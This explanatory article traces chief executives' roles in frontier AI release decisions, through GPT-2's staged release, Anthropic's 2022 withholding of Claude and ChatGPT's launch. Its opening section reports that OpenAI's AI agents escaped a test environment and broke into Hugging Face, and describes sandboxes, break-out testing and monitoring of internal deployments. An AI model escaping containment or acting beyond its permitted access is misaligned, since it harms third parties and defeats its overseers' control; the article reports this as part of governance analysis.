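# Chief executives' decisions to release or withhold frontier AI models

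## How a frontier model is released and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability existing at the time. Only a few companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. After training a new model, a company must decide whether to make it available outside the company and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. These release decisions have drawn attention well beyond the industry since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. A powerful model can help many people but can also help some of them do harm, and if a company waits, a rival may launch first. The chief executive usually makes the final decision, but their role and reasons in a particular case are often much harder to find out.

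### From training to launch

Work on a model starts with pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model can continue a passage fluently but follows instructions badly. To correct this, the company trains it further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts.

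Employees normally get the model before any customer does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, with no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. Once employees use the model for practical work, OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which the model can use tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment.

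OpenAI tightened these rules after July 2026, when its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill of the training runs it covers. Such precautions compete with other uses of the same machines, so somebody senior has to approve the expense.

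A company can also benefit from using a model internally while withholding it from the public. METR, an independent organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and found three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had ended between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

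Before launch, testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon, and for signs that the model deceives its users or evades control. They also try to talk it out of its refusals. The company publishes a summary in a system card, a report on the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. A bad result more often adds conditions to a release than prevents it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity. OpenAI went ahead with stronger safeguards and planned to start with a limited group of users, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says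 upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

Someone also has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and competent people disagree about that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. By then Anthropic had reworded its threshold for automated research twice in one year, and it concedes in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

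### Forms of release

In a limited release, the company gives the model only to users it has selected. A general release opens it to any paying or free user, through an app or a programming interface that lets other software call the model. A research preview is a launch presented as a trial to learn from users. The label doesn't limit who gets access, so a research preview can reach as many people as a general release.

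All of these leave the model on computers that the company controls. Users send requests and receive answers, but they do not receive the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. The company can therefore add filters, expel a user, or switch the model off. It cannot take back what the model has already written or undo an attack that somebody has carried out with it, and rivals will still know that such a model is possible. Withdrawing the model also becomes harder over time, as customers build products on it.

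Publishing a model's weights is the one choice about a model that a chief executive cannot reverse. The weights are the model's parameters, and once the company publishes them, anyone may download them. People around the world can then run their own copies without the developer seeing how they use them, and can retrain the model to drop its refusals. The company may delete its own copy or publish a better model, but neither step recalls the copies already downloaded.

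### Who signs

A company's safety framework, its published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release can proceed, usually specifies who approves. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on a risk assessment and the deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members. They need the explicit approval of both only where the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, "OpenAI Leadership" (the chief executive or a person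 he designates) approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. Its November account still gives the advisory group and the board committee their roles, but says only that they "may" review and oversee a decision. OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves the decision to "corporate governance bodies", including an AGI Safety Council, and does not name any individual, including Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

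Anthropic's chief executive and the officer sign a Risk Report, which appears every three to six months and covers all the company's public models together. Their signatures do not cover individual launches between reports, which rely on system cards and on the officer's separate duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions.

The chief executive often has the final say, partly because the companies' written policies give it to him. The advisory groups below him make recommendations, and the board above him supervises, often after the fact. At Anthropic, the board normally receives the decision after the two signatories have made it. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, gave the board the right to reverse Leadership's decisions, ETV Bharat reported. But to use such a right, directors must learn of the problem in time and then overrule the person they chose to run the company.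 The chief executive also controls the budget and the schedule, so he can settle a good deal before anyone is formally asked to decide.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 version made a promised delay depend partly on the company's lead over its rivals. The Trust can request an outside review, and reviewers such as METR may publish their disagreement, but no outsider can veto a launch under the policy.

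### Tracing a decision to one person

A company's decision to release or withhold a model is not necessarily its chief executive's, even where the rules give the chief executive the final say. The chief executive may have forced the decision through against advice, approved what everyone already wanted, or delegated it and heard about it later. Determining which happened requires evidence, which varies greatly in quality.

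The best evidence of who made a decision is documents from the time, such as emails and board minutes, and testimony under oath. People who write an email before a launch do not yet know how the launch will turn out, and a witness who lies in court risks prosecution. Even this evidence can mislead, since people write some emails with a future reader in mind. The next best evidence is a first-hand account from the chief executive or another named participant, who knows things no outsider can but has reasons to tell them in a flattering way. Press reports based on unnamed sources come third. Readers cannot tell whether the source was in the meeting or holds a grudge, so these reports are more reliable when several outlets confirm them independently and the company does not dispute them. The weakest evidence is an inference that the chief executive must have approved a decision because of the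 office he held. For example, OpenAI's statement of November 2026 that it is holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra uses "we" throughout. Readers can reasonably guess from Sam Altman's position as chief executive that he made the decision, but the statement does not confirm it.

The evidence about a single decision can vary in quality, so some parts of an account may deserve more trust than others. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the danger from AI depends largely on the choices of its developers and the societies around them. He also announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January to improve its own security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI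 model to January*, he added that no incident had prompted the delay. This account is first-hand, but it is also flattering to Anthropic. However, the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The opinion blog Tech Trenches, which is thoroughly hostile to Anthropic, accepts that there was a delay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The delay itself is therefore fairly well supported, while its exact length and motive rest on Anthropic's word.

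Chief executives know that people may doubt their explanations for releasing or withholding models. Replying to a critic in 2026, Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including the delay of a model called Mythos, and granted that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The blogger thezvi, who relates the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the disadvantages were substantial but thinks that other considerations forced several of the decisions. Accepting a disadvantage is some evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show which of several reasons mattered most. Pachocki's statement that OpenAI had underestimated its own model deserves more credit than most corporate explanations because it is an admission rather than a boast.

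The record also has gaps that grading cannot fix. Companies announce their launches, but they tend to announce a delay when it reflects well on them or when reporters have found out. When a company quietly drops a model, or launches one because nobody thought to object, the decision may leave no record. METR's investigators learned of Models 2 to 4 only because Anthropic gave them access, and they also came across a model from 2022 that the company had never released. The cases that outsiders can reconstruct are therefore a skewed sample, which probably overrepresents dramatic decisions and decisions that reflect well on companies.

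### The staged release of GPT-2

An early and much-cited case shows how easily people attribute a release decision to the wrong person. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of English in a matching style. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes but published only the smallest. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it was concerned that people might use the model maliciously to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure and released the larger versions over the following nine months.

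| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version published | Versions still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (OpenAI at first gave 117 million) | three |
| May | 355 million | two |
| 20 August | 774 million | one |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | none |

Each of these steps released open weights, which OpenAI could not recall. It therefore released a weaker version first and watched how people used it, while outside researchers studied the risks of the stronger ones.

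The delay achieved less than the dates suggest, because in August 2019 two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already in circulation. No well-documented wave of abuse followed, an outcome consistent with both critics' and defenders' views of the delay. Critics, some of whom had accused OpenAI of courting publicity from the start, said it proved the fear had been overblown. OpenAI's defenders replied that the model's safety was only clear in hindsight, and that the laboratory had practised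 a habit it would need later.

When OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was withholding GPT-2, Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI presented him as its chief executive on 11 March, twenty-five days later. People often describe the decision as his because he has led OpenAI for so long. If we assume that the chief executive decides, the May, August and November releases were his decisions, but the original choice to withhold was not. Tech Trenches instead links the episode to Amodei, who led the research team that built GPT-2 and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021. He was closer to the model than Altman was, but leading that team does not show that he decided on its release. OpenAI had no safety framework until December 2023, so there is no rule from 2019 specifying who had to approve a release.

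## Claude in 2022, a finished model withheld

Three years after GPT-2, Amodei faced a similar choice at his own company, Anthropic. In the summer of 2022 it had about 50 employees and a working chatbot named Claude. Anthropic withheld Claude until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Many people who worry about AI risk took the delay as a sign that Amodei would put safety ahead of money, and he still cites it himself. But accounts of the reasons vary somewhat, and part of the delay probably had a more ordinary cause.

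### What Anthropic had in 2022

The earliest known account of the decision is a short passage in Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety*, dated 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had prioritized safety research over public deployment.

Two co-founders have since described that early version. Ben Mann recalled in 2025 that staff could use it in Slack, an office chat service, by the spring of 2022. According to the transcript in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Tom Brown told Y Combinator in August 2025 that Anthropic had a Slack version perhaps nine months before ChatGPT, which would mean about the end of February 2022. One of Brown's interviewers remembered it too, because Y Combinator had the bot in its own Slack. This recollection supports the co-founders' accounts from outside Anthropic, and it means that at least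 one other organisation was trying Claude in 2022.

*Inside Anthropic*, Billy Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, places the decision in the summer. Perrigo writes that Anthropic had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, that the team was in awe of it, and that Amodei chose to keep testing it internally. ChatGPT appeared about three months later, so Amodei probably made the choice around the end of August. The spring and summer dates are consistent if the company had a rough version first and a polished one a few months later, but nobody at Anthropic has said so explicitly.

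The March 2023 launch was also a limited release. The general public got access only with Claude 2, on 11 July 2023, well over a year after the Slack version.

Amodei's part in the decision is better documented than in most such cases. Perrigo spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters, interviewed Amodei for two hours and spoke to nine senior employees, and he describes the decision as Amodei's. Amodei did not dispute that. He told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut". In other interviews, he and Brown both say "we", and neither names anyone who wanted to launch or argued against it. Brown's account sounds more like a group that hadn't made up its mind than a dispute. They didn't know whether a launch would be good for the world, and they had not thought hard about how the company was supposed to do good. Amodei certainly approved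 the decision, but it is unknown whether he had to impose it on anyone.

### The reasons given since

Amodei has explained the decision in public at least three times: to Perrigo in May 2024, at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, and to the Indian podcaster Nikhil Kamath in February 2026, in an interview that NDTV reported. The company's essay and the two co-founders' recollections bring the number of accounts to six.

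| Date | Account | Reason for waiting | Length or cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic | Safety research came first; reluctance to speed up AI progress | Not stated |
| May 2024 | Amodei, to Perrigo | More safety testing; fear of triggering a race | Probably billions of dollars, in Perrigo's estimate |
| March 2025 | Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations | Doubt about the model's safety properties; doubt about starting a race | Roughly six months |
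| 2025 | Mann | Fear of acceleration | Not stated |
| August 2025 | Brown, in InfoCaptor's transcript | Doubt whether a launch would be good for the world | Anthropic built the systems for a launch too late |
| February 2026 | Amodei, to Kamath, via NDTV | Fear of an arms race that would leave too little time to build safely | "Very commercially expensive" |

No account disputes that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back partly because of what a launch might set off. Anthropic had already expressed a similar worry by March 2023. In its essay that month, it did not use the word "race" about Claude, but it wrote that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities and that it usually did not publish its work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field.

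The accounts are less consistent about safety testing. In 2023 Anthropic described safety *research*, with Claude as the object of study. Perrigo wrote of safety *testing*, which suggests the company was checking whether the model was fit to release. By 2026 Amodei was talking about the time the whole industry would need to build such systems safely, and no longer about a flaw in Claude.

A company waiting for test results would launch once the results were good, whereas a company that didn't want to start a race would wait until somebody else had started one. Anthropic launched after ChatGPT and gave that as the reason. The 2023 essay says that the company began deploying Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed, and Amodei told Kamath that the company felt free to release its model because the arms race had "kicked off". Nobody at Anthropic has described a test that Claude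 had to pass first. The testing may well have been useful, and Amodei may well have been unsure what the model would do when the public used it, but the fear of a race explains the timing much better.

The commercial loss has also become more prominent over the years. Anthropic didn't mention it in 2023, but three years later Amodei said that the company had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI by waiting. That may be true, but he could not have known it in the summer of 2022. Perrigo writes that Amodei knew a launch could bring Anthropic fame and fortune. However, one of Brown's interviewers pointed out that before ChatGPT nobody knew a chatbot would be such a big deal, and OpenAI itself presented ChatGPT as a trial. Amodei gave up an opportunity of unknown size, which is easier than giving up one known to be worth billions of dollars.

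Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a report on costly signals for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Costly signals are acts that make a stated intention believable because someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing them. Toner and her co-authors used the delay of Claude as an example, and argued that it showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have provoked. But a signal's credibility depends on how much the sender expected to lose, and most of Anthropic's losses became visible only afterwards, which makes the delay weaker evidence of Amodei's priorities. Anthropic also benefited from the delay. Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community trusted Amodei more than his rivals because of it, and that trust could help a small company recruit the safety-minded researchers it needed.

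No public document from 2022 records the decision or the reason for it, and all six accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when restraint made a better story. But a decision to put research before a product was consistent with what Anthropic said around that time. Its researchers warned in a 2022 paper that profit and prestige would push companies to deploy large models without knowing what those models could do. Matuschak's page of notes on the company, *Anthropic AI*, includes two earlier statements of purpose. In May 2021 Anthropic said that it would make research advances first and then deploy systems that benefit people, and in March 2022 Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, said that the founders had wanted to bring the group together for focused research.

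### Whether Anthropic could have launched

Brown, who has been responsible for much of Anthropic's computing, said the company would not have had the serving infrastructure to launch Claude in 2022, a point Amodei's accounts leave out. Serving infrastructure is the computers and software that answer many users at once. Training a model doesn't require it, and in Anthropic's first year Brown had worked mainly on training systems and on getting enough computing power for training.

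Brown says Anthropic was slow to build the infrastructure because it wasn't sure it wanted to launch. His account doesn't quite support the view that Anthropic lacked the capacity to launch and presented the delay as a principled choice. He regards the slow start as a mistake and says the company hesitated too long. Because of the delay, by late summer Amodei did not have a product he could release the following week. The alternative to waiting was to start building, and then perhaps to launch some months later.

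The dates support Brown's account. Once ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, Anthropic could no longer avoid starting a race by withholding Claude, yet it took more than three months to launch the model, and then only for approved users. If the delay was roughly six months, as Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, about half of it came after ChatGPT, when the reason he usually gives no longer applied. Missing infrastructure would explain that half well. Continued testing might also explain it, though nobody has given that as a reason.

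Anthropic also had no settled plan to sell anything. Amodei told Fortune that when the founders started out, they had no idea how or when the company would make money. Brown said they did not know whether they would make a product at all. Probably nobody's job in 2022 depended on releasing Claude, and a company without a sales target has less reason to hurry. This is an inference from the founders' general remarks about the company, and none of them has said that Anthropic waited because it lacked a product team.

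Money may have mattered too, more for the end of the delay than for its beginning. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, had put $500 million into Anthropic, so the company could afford to wait. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Anthropic began letting a few outside users try Claude about two months later, and Google invested some $300 million about a month after that. Anthropic may have released Claude because it had lost its largest backer and needed to show the next one a product. But ChatGPT's release, also in November, gave Anthropic another reason to launch, and the timing doesn't show how much each event contributed.

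### Whether waiting slowed the race

Amodei told Kamath only that the world "probably" gained a few months from the decision. The gain was at most three months, assuming that Anthropic would otherwise have launched Claude at the end of August 2022 and that Claude would have caused the same frenzy of investment as ChatGPT did. Counting from the spring version gives about nine months, but according to Brown, Anthropic could not have served the users.

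Withholding Claude delayed the race by somewhere between nothing and three months. The three-month figure assumes that Anthropic, then a little-known start-up, would have drawn as much attention with Claude as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and that it could have handled the demand. If Claude had launched to a few thousand approved users and some admiring posts by programmers, the race might have started no earlier than it did. The value of any delay depends on how people used it, and hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew they had extra time.

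Some critics think the effect was even smaller, or the opposite of what Amodei intended. They argue that people at OpenAI heard about Claude during 2022, and that OpenAI built or hurried ChatGPT in response. On this view, Anthropic started the race just by having the model, and withholding it only meant that someone else got the credit.

The evidence that a Claude demonstration inspired ChatGPT is thin. The clearest version of the claim comes from a participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 essay, who treated it as known that Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. His best guess was that ChatGPT existed in large part because someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration. He gave this a probability of about 30%, and called it his best guess only because there were so many other possibilities. He named no witness and gave no date. A leak could have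 happened through ordinary contacts, since Claude was running in Y Combinator's Slack and people there know many others in the industry. Reporters have also written that OpenAI brought ChatGPT's launch forward after hearing rumours of a rival chatbot. But influencing the launch date is much less significant than inspiring the product, and OpenAI had been building language models for years without prompting from Anthropic.

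Another participant in the same discussion replied that a rumour about a model speeds up the field less than a launch does. He ranked a laboratory's options by how much they speed up the field. Building nothing does the least, and building a model in complete secrecy does a little more. Next come building one that competitors find out about, showing it off in public, and releasing it to customers with heavy publicity. He argued that Anthropic stopped at the third step and OpenAI went to the last, so OpenAI should answer for the effects of its launch.

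This seems right about the blame for the frenzy. A rumour could have influenced a few dozen people at one company, while ChatGPT influenced Google, Microsoft, venture capitalists and, before long, several governments. The critics' answer was that an act can be harmful even when worse ones were available. Knowing that something works is often most of what a competitor needs, so a laboratory that trains a frontier model and lets word get out has already helped its competitors. If that harm is serious, Amodei's decision to train Claude mattered more than his decision about whether to release it. Anthropic defended the training in its March 2023 essay on the grounds that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. It conceded that this left it with a difficult trade-off, since such research could also speed up the deployment of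 dangerous technology.

Amodei doesn't claim that the delay prevented anything. He compared his position in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry so that careful companies no longer lost out.

### The dispute over pushing the frontier

The 2022 decision may have followed from a general policy. If Anthropic withheld Claude because it never wanted to be first with a more powerful model, it should have kept letting rivals go first. Several people who spoke to Amodei at the time believed this was the plan.

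Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote publicly that he understood the company to have a policy of not advancing the frontier. He later took the statement down. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, when Claude was finished and ChatGPT was a month away. He came away with the same impression, that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier to study them, but would sell only the second-best and wait for another company to release something better before catching up. A critic of Anthropic has since reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, understood Amodei the same way.

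For more than a year Anthropic's releases fitted the description. Claude 1 came after ChatGPT. Claude 2 could take in longer documents than any other decent model on the market, but Gwern judged it substantially weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, and this time no other company had gone first. Perrigo reported that it outperformed GPT-4 and Google's Gemini and was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Anthropic did not announce a change of policy, and by its own account it had no such policy.

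When asked about this, some employees said that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, but had been closer to the company's working priority a couple of years earlier. One employee, who had moved in AI safety circles since before Anthropic existed, said he had hardly heard of the idea before Claude 3 came out. When someone objected that another staff member had called it widespread in 2022, he replied that colleagues had certainly talked about thinking carefully about when to release things, but that he had always taken this as general strategic thinking rather than a promise.

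These recollections can all be honest. Moskovitz, Gwern and Singh spoke to Amodei as outsiders, and two of them had invested or worked for an investor. Amodei had good reason to reassure them, and they had good reason to remember it. One person can easily mistake a hedged statement for a promise, but three people are less likely to make the same mistake. Still, nobody has produced a written promise. Gwern published his recollection only after the subject had become contentious, and Singh's is second-hand.

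The founders were still working out Anthropic's policy on scaling at about the time Amodei discussed it with Gwern. In a recorded conversation among the founders, one of them recalled a discussion in late 2022 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about whether to stop scaling up models at a fixed point until they had solved certain safety problems. They replaced the single cap with a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and safeguards, and this grew into the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Amodei may have described an intention that he held sincerely in October and no longer held a year later.

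If so, critics can still fairly complain that an investor who put in money on the understanding that Anthropic would stay a step behind deserved to hear that it no longer meant to. In the same conversation, a founder said one of the company's early lessons was to "make less promises and keep more of them". That is sound advice, but it doesn't cover cases where a listener mistakes a remark for a promise and nobody corrects them. By then the founders were arguing nearly the opposite of the second-best policy. They said a company had to be competitive, and in some cases lead the industry, to show others that safety and success could go together.

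Claude 3 did not break any rule that Anthropic had published. In its March 2023 essay, the company said it planned to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. The policy that followed in September set conditions on safeguards but none on rivals' releases, so Anthropic could release a model that led the field if the precautions were good enough. Amodei's description of 2022 has changed to fit this policy. Speaking to Kamath, he called the gap between what Claude could do and what the public had seen a "one-time overhang", which presents the decision to wait as an isolated episode. In October 2022, Gwern had understood it as a practice Anthropic intended to continue.

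## ChatGPT, a launch presented as a trial

While Anthropic was keeping Claude in-house in the autumn of 2022, OpenAI also had an unreleased chatbot, which few people there thought much of. The company set it aside, revived it in November and launched it as ChatGPT on the 30th, free to anyone who signed up. More than a million people tried it in the first five days. The people who approved the launch seem to have expected a small event, but it started the race that Amodei says he had been afraid of starting. Sam Altman argued for the launch among OpenAI's executives. At least two members of the board responsible for supervising him say nobody told them beforehand.

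### The chatbot on the shelf

ChatGPT began as a way to improve language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 often failed to produce what a user wanted, and one team thought reinforcement learning could correct this. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), the team chose conversation because people who talk to a chatbot constantly give it feedback, which makes it easy to tell good answers from bad ones. The team started building the chatbot in early 2022.

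ChatGPT's testers were lukewarm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, told Kahn that they weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. In September 2026, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had used about 200 testers and had needed to pay them.

Staff were no keener. In a February 2023 Forbes article, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Brockman said that "none of us were that enamored by it". According to Forbes, Altman and his colleagues decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the general chatbot and concentrate on chatbots for particular fields. Kahn writes that these were meant to help professionals, but that OpenAI had trouble building them, partly because it lacked the right training data. Forbes adds that they did not catch on inside the company either. In November OpenAI returned to the general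 chatbot, a decision Brockman described as almost a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the debate that followed to CNBC in December 2023. According to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*, the executive team spent an entire meeting, weeks before the launch, on whether to release the chatbot at all. Some executives doubted that releasing it was right or worth their time. OpenAI was short of the specialised chips its models run on, and it saw itself mainly as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. If Forbes is right that OpenAI reversed course in November, the meeting probably took place in the first half of that month.

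On 30 November Altman posted a link to ChatGPT on Twitter. He described it as an early demonstration with many limitations and "very much a research release". OpenAI called it a "low-key research preview". Within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept, users in Japan overloaded the servers.

### Altman's part

Lightcap is the main source for what Altman wanted. He recalled that Altman strongly favored "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about talking to a model in text. The account is first-hand, but Lightcap gave it a year after the launch, when ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users and Altman had just survived an attempt to remove him, so Lightcap had little to lose by crediting his boss with foresight.

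However, Altman's launch-day posts, written before he could know the result, support Lightcap. In the thread where he played down the product, he also predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal". He evidently believed in the idea of talking to a computer, whatever he thought of this version.

The Forbes account complicates this a little because it places Altman among those who shelved the chatbot earlier that autumn. He may have changed his mind when the specialised bots failed, or he may have gone along with the new plan without much liking it. Brockman told Kahn that he had been among those who didn't know whether the launch would work, so there was a real disagreement. Neither he nor Lightcap named anyone who opposed the launch outright. Lightcap's remark about "the right thing to do" could refer to safety worries, but the details he gave were about chips and the company's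 line of business.

It is fairly well established that Altman wanted the launch and got it. Whether he persuaded the doubters or overruled them is unknown.

### Reasons for launching in November

OpenAI's stated reason for releasing ChatGPT was to learn from users. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined its board after the attempt to remove Altman, wrote in 2024 that the company had released it as a research project to find out how useful its models were in conversation, Business Insider reports. That fits the chatbot's origins and the trouble with the testers, who hadn't known what to ask. The public readily found uses for ChatGPT, and in its first 24 hours, according to Kahn, people used it to debug code, invent a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, ask medical questions and do homework, among other things.

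Brockman gave Stratechery a different reason. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, a much stronger model, and he wanted the company to test its systems for serving a chatbot before launching that model in March. His 2023 remarks make the decision sound more like a gamble on a failing project than a rehearsal. The two descriptions are compatible, because a launch that few people are likely to notice is a good time to find out what breaks. A lot did break, including the login system. But Brockman described ChatGPT as preparation for GPT-4 after GPT-4 had succeeded, so hindsight may have made the rehearsal seem more important than it was at the time.

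Neither reason explains why a product that was sitting unreleased in the autumn had to be released by the end of November. The reported rumours of Anthropic's chatbot would explain it. Brockman did not mention Anthropic in either of his accounts of the launch, though an executive would have little reason to volunteer it. The team had started building in early 2022, at about the time Anthropic's staff were first trying Claude, so the rumours can explain only the hurry to release the product, not the decision to build it. If they do explain the hurry, OpenAI was trying to beat a launch that was not about to happen.

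Forbes points to broader competition. It mentions the burst of activity around tools such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had published with open weights in August 2022. OpenAI had its own image generator, DALL-E 2, and could see how quickly other companies were copying it. On this account, OpenAI's executives could conclude, even without a rumour about a particular rival, that the public was ready to play with AI and that somebody else would supply the tools if they did not.

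Kahn also suggests money as a possible motive. OpenAI was raising a large round of capital, and Fortune saw internal documents projecting a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of just under $30 million. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence. That is plausible, because executives who expected a modest demonstration had no reason to count on the investor frenzy that followed. Microsoft, which announced an investment of up to $10 billion in January 2023, had also been investing in OpenAI since 2019.

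Altman and his colleagues expected a far smaller response to ChatGPT than it received. Karen Hao reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. The passage that Willison reproduces attributes the story to a single unnamed employee. Altman's own estimate is surprisingly close to that highest guess. He told an audience of investors in January 2023 that he would have expected about one order of magnitude less of everything. A tenth of a million users is 100,000, although he was speaking loosely and mostly about the hype.

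Brockman gave Stratechery a plausible explanation for the error. He said that when OpenAI's staff get a new model, they see only the flaws in the old one. They had been using GPT-4 since about August, and ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5, which looked so poor by comparison that he couldn't imagine anyone wanting it. Their experience with GPT-4 therefore made it hard for them to guess how ChatGPT would strike people who had never seen anything like it. John Schulman, one of the researchers behind ChatGPT, expected it to gain a following, but not such a large one.

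### What the label "preview" changed

Calling a launch a research preview is fair to users because it prepares them for faults. At OpenAI the label also reflected, and probably reinforced, a belief that the launch needed little preparation. Hao reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. The phrase "low-key research preview" became an office joke that staff had printed on laptop stickers.

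The launch did not seem major because ChatGPT was a new interface on an old model. Outside developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's programming interface since March 2022, and eight months of use had produced no disaster. ChatGPT did not appear to make anything dangerous possible that customers could not already do with GPT-3.5. No safety framework was in place yet, so the executives had to judge for themselves which launches were major.

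This reasoning is sound for dangers that come from a model's abilities. If GPT-3.5 couldn't help a criminal in March, it was unlikely to help him much in November. But OpenAI had also trained the chatbot further for conversation and removed the main obstacle to using it. Developers had to write software to use GPT-3.5, whereas a schoolchild could open ChatGPT and start typing. Some harms depend mostly on how many people use a system and how much they know about it. ChatGPT gave fluent answers that were sometimes false, and it could not cite its sources. These flaws were a nuisance to programmers who expected them, but a bigger problem among a million users who were unaware of them.

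Google, Microsoft and investors responded to the size of ChatGPT's audience. An old model with an enormous audience alarmed them more than a better model that hardly anyone had seen, so the model's age was also no guide to how rivals would react to the launch.

Trials usually have a limited number of participants and an end date. Anyone could join this one, and OpenAI announced no date on which it would stop and consider the results. It could have capped the number of users. The highest bet in the office pool was 100,000, so by the staff's own forecast a cap at that level would have excluded no one. It would have kept the launch to the size the executives thought they were approving, limited the load on the servers, and still given OpenAI 500 times as many people to learn from as it had paid testers. But it would also have meant turning away many people who wanted to use ChatGPT, and few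 companies would have kept a cap in place after the first day.

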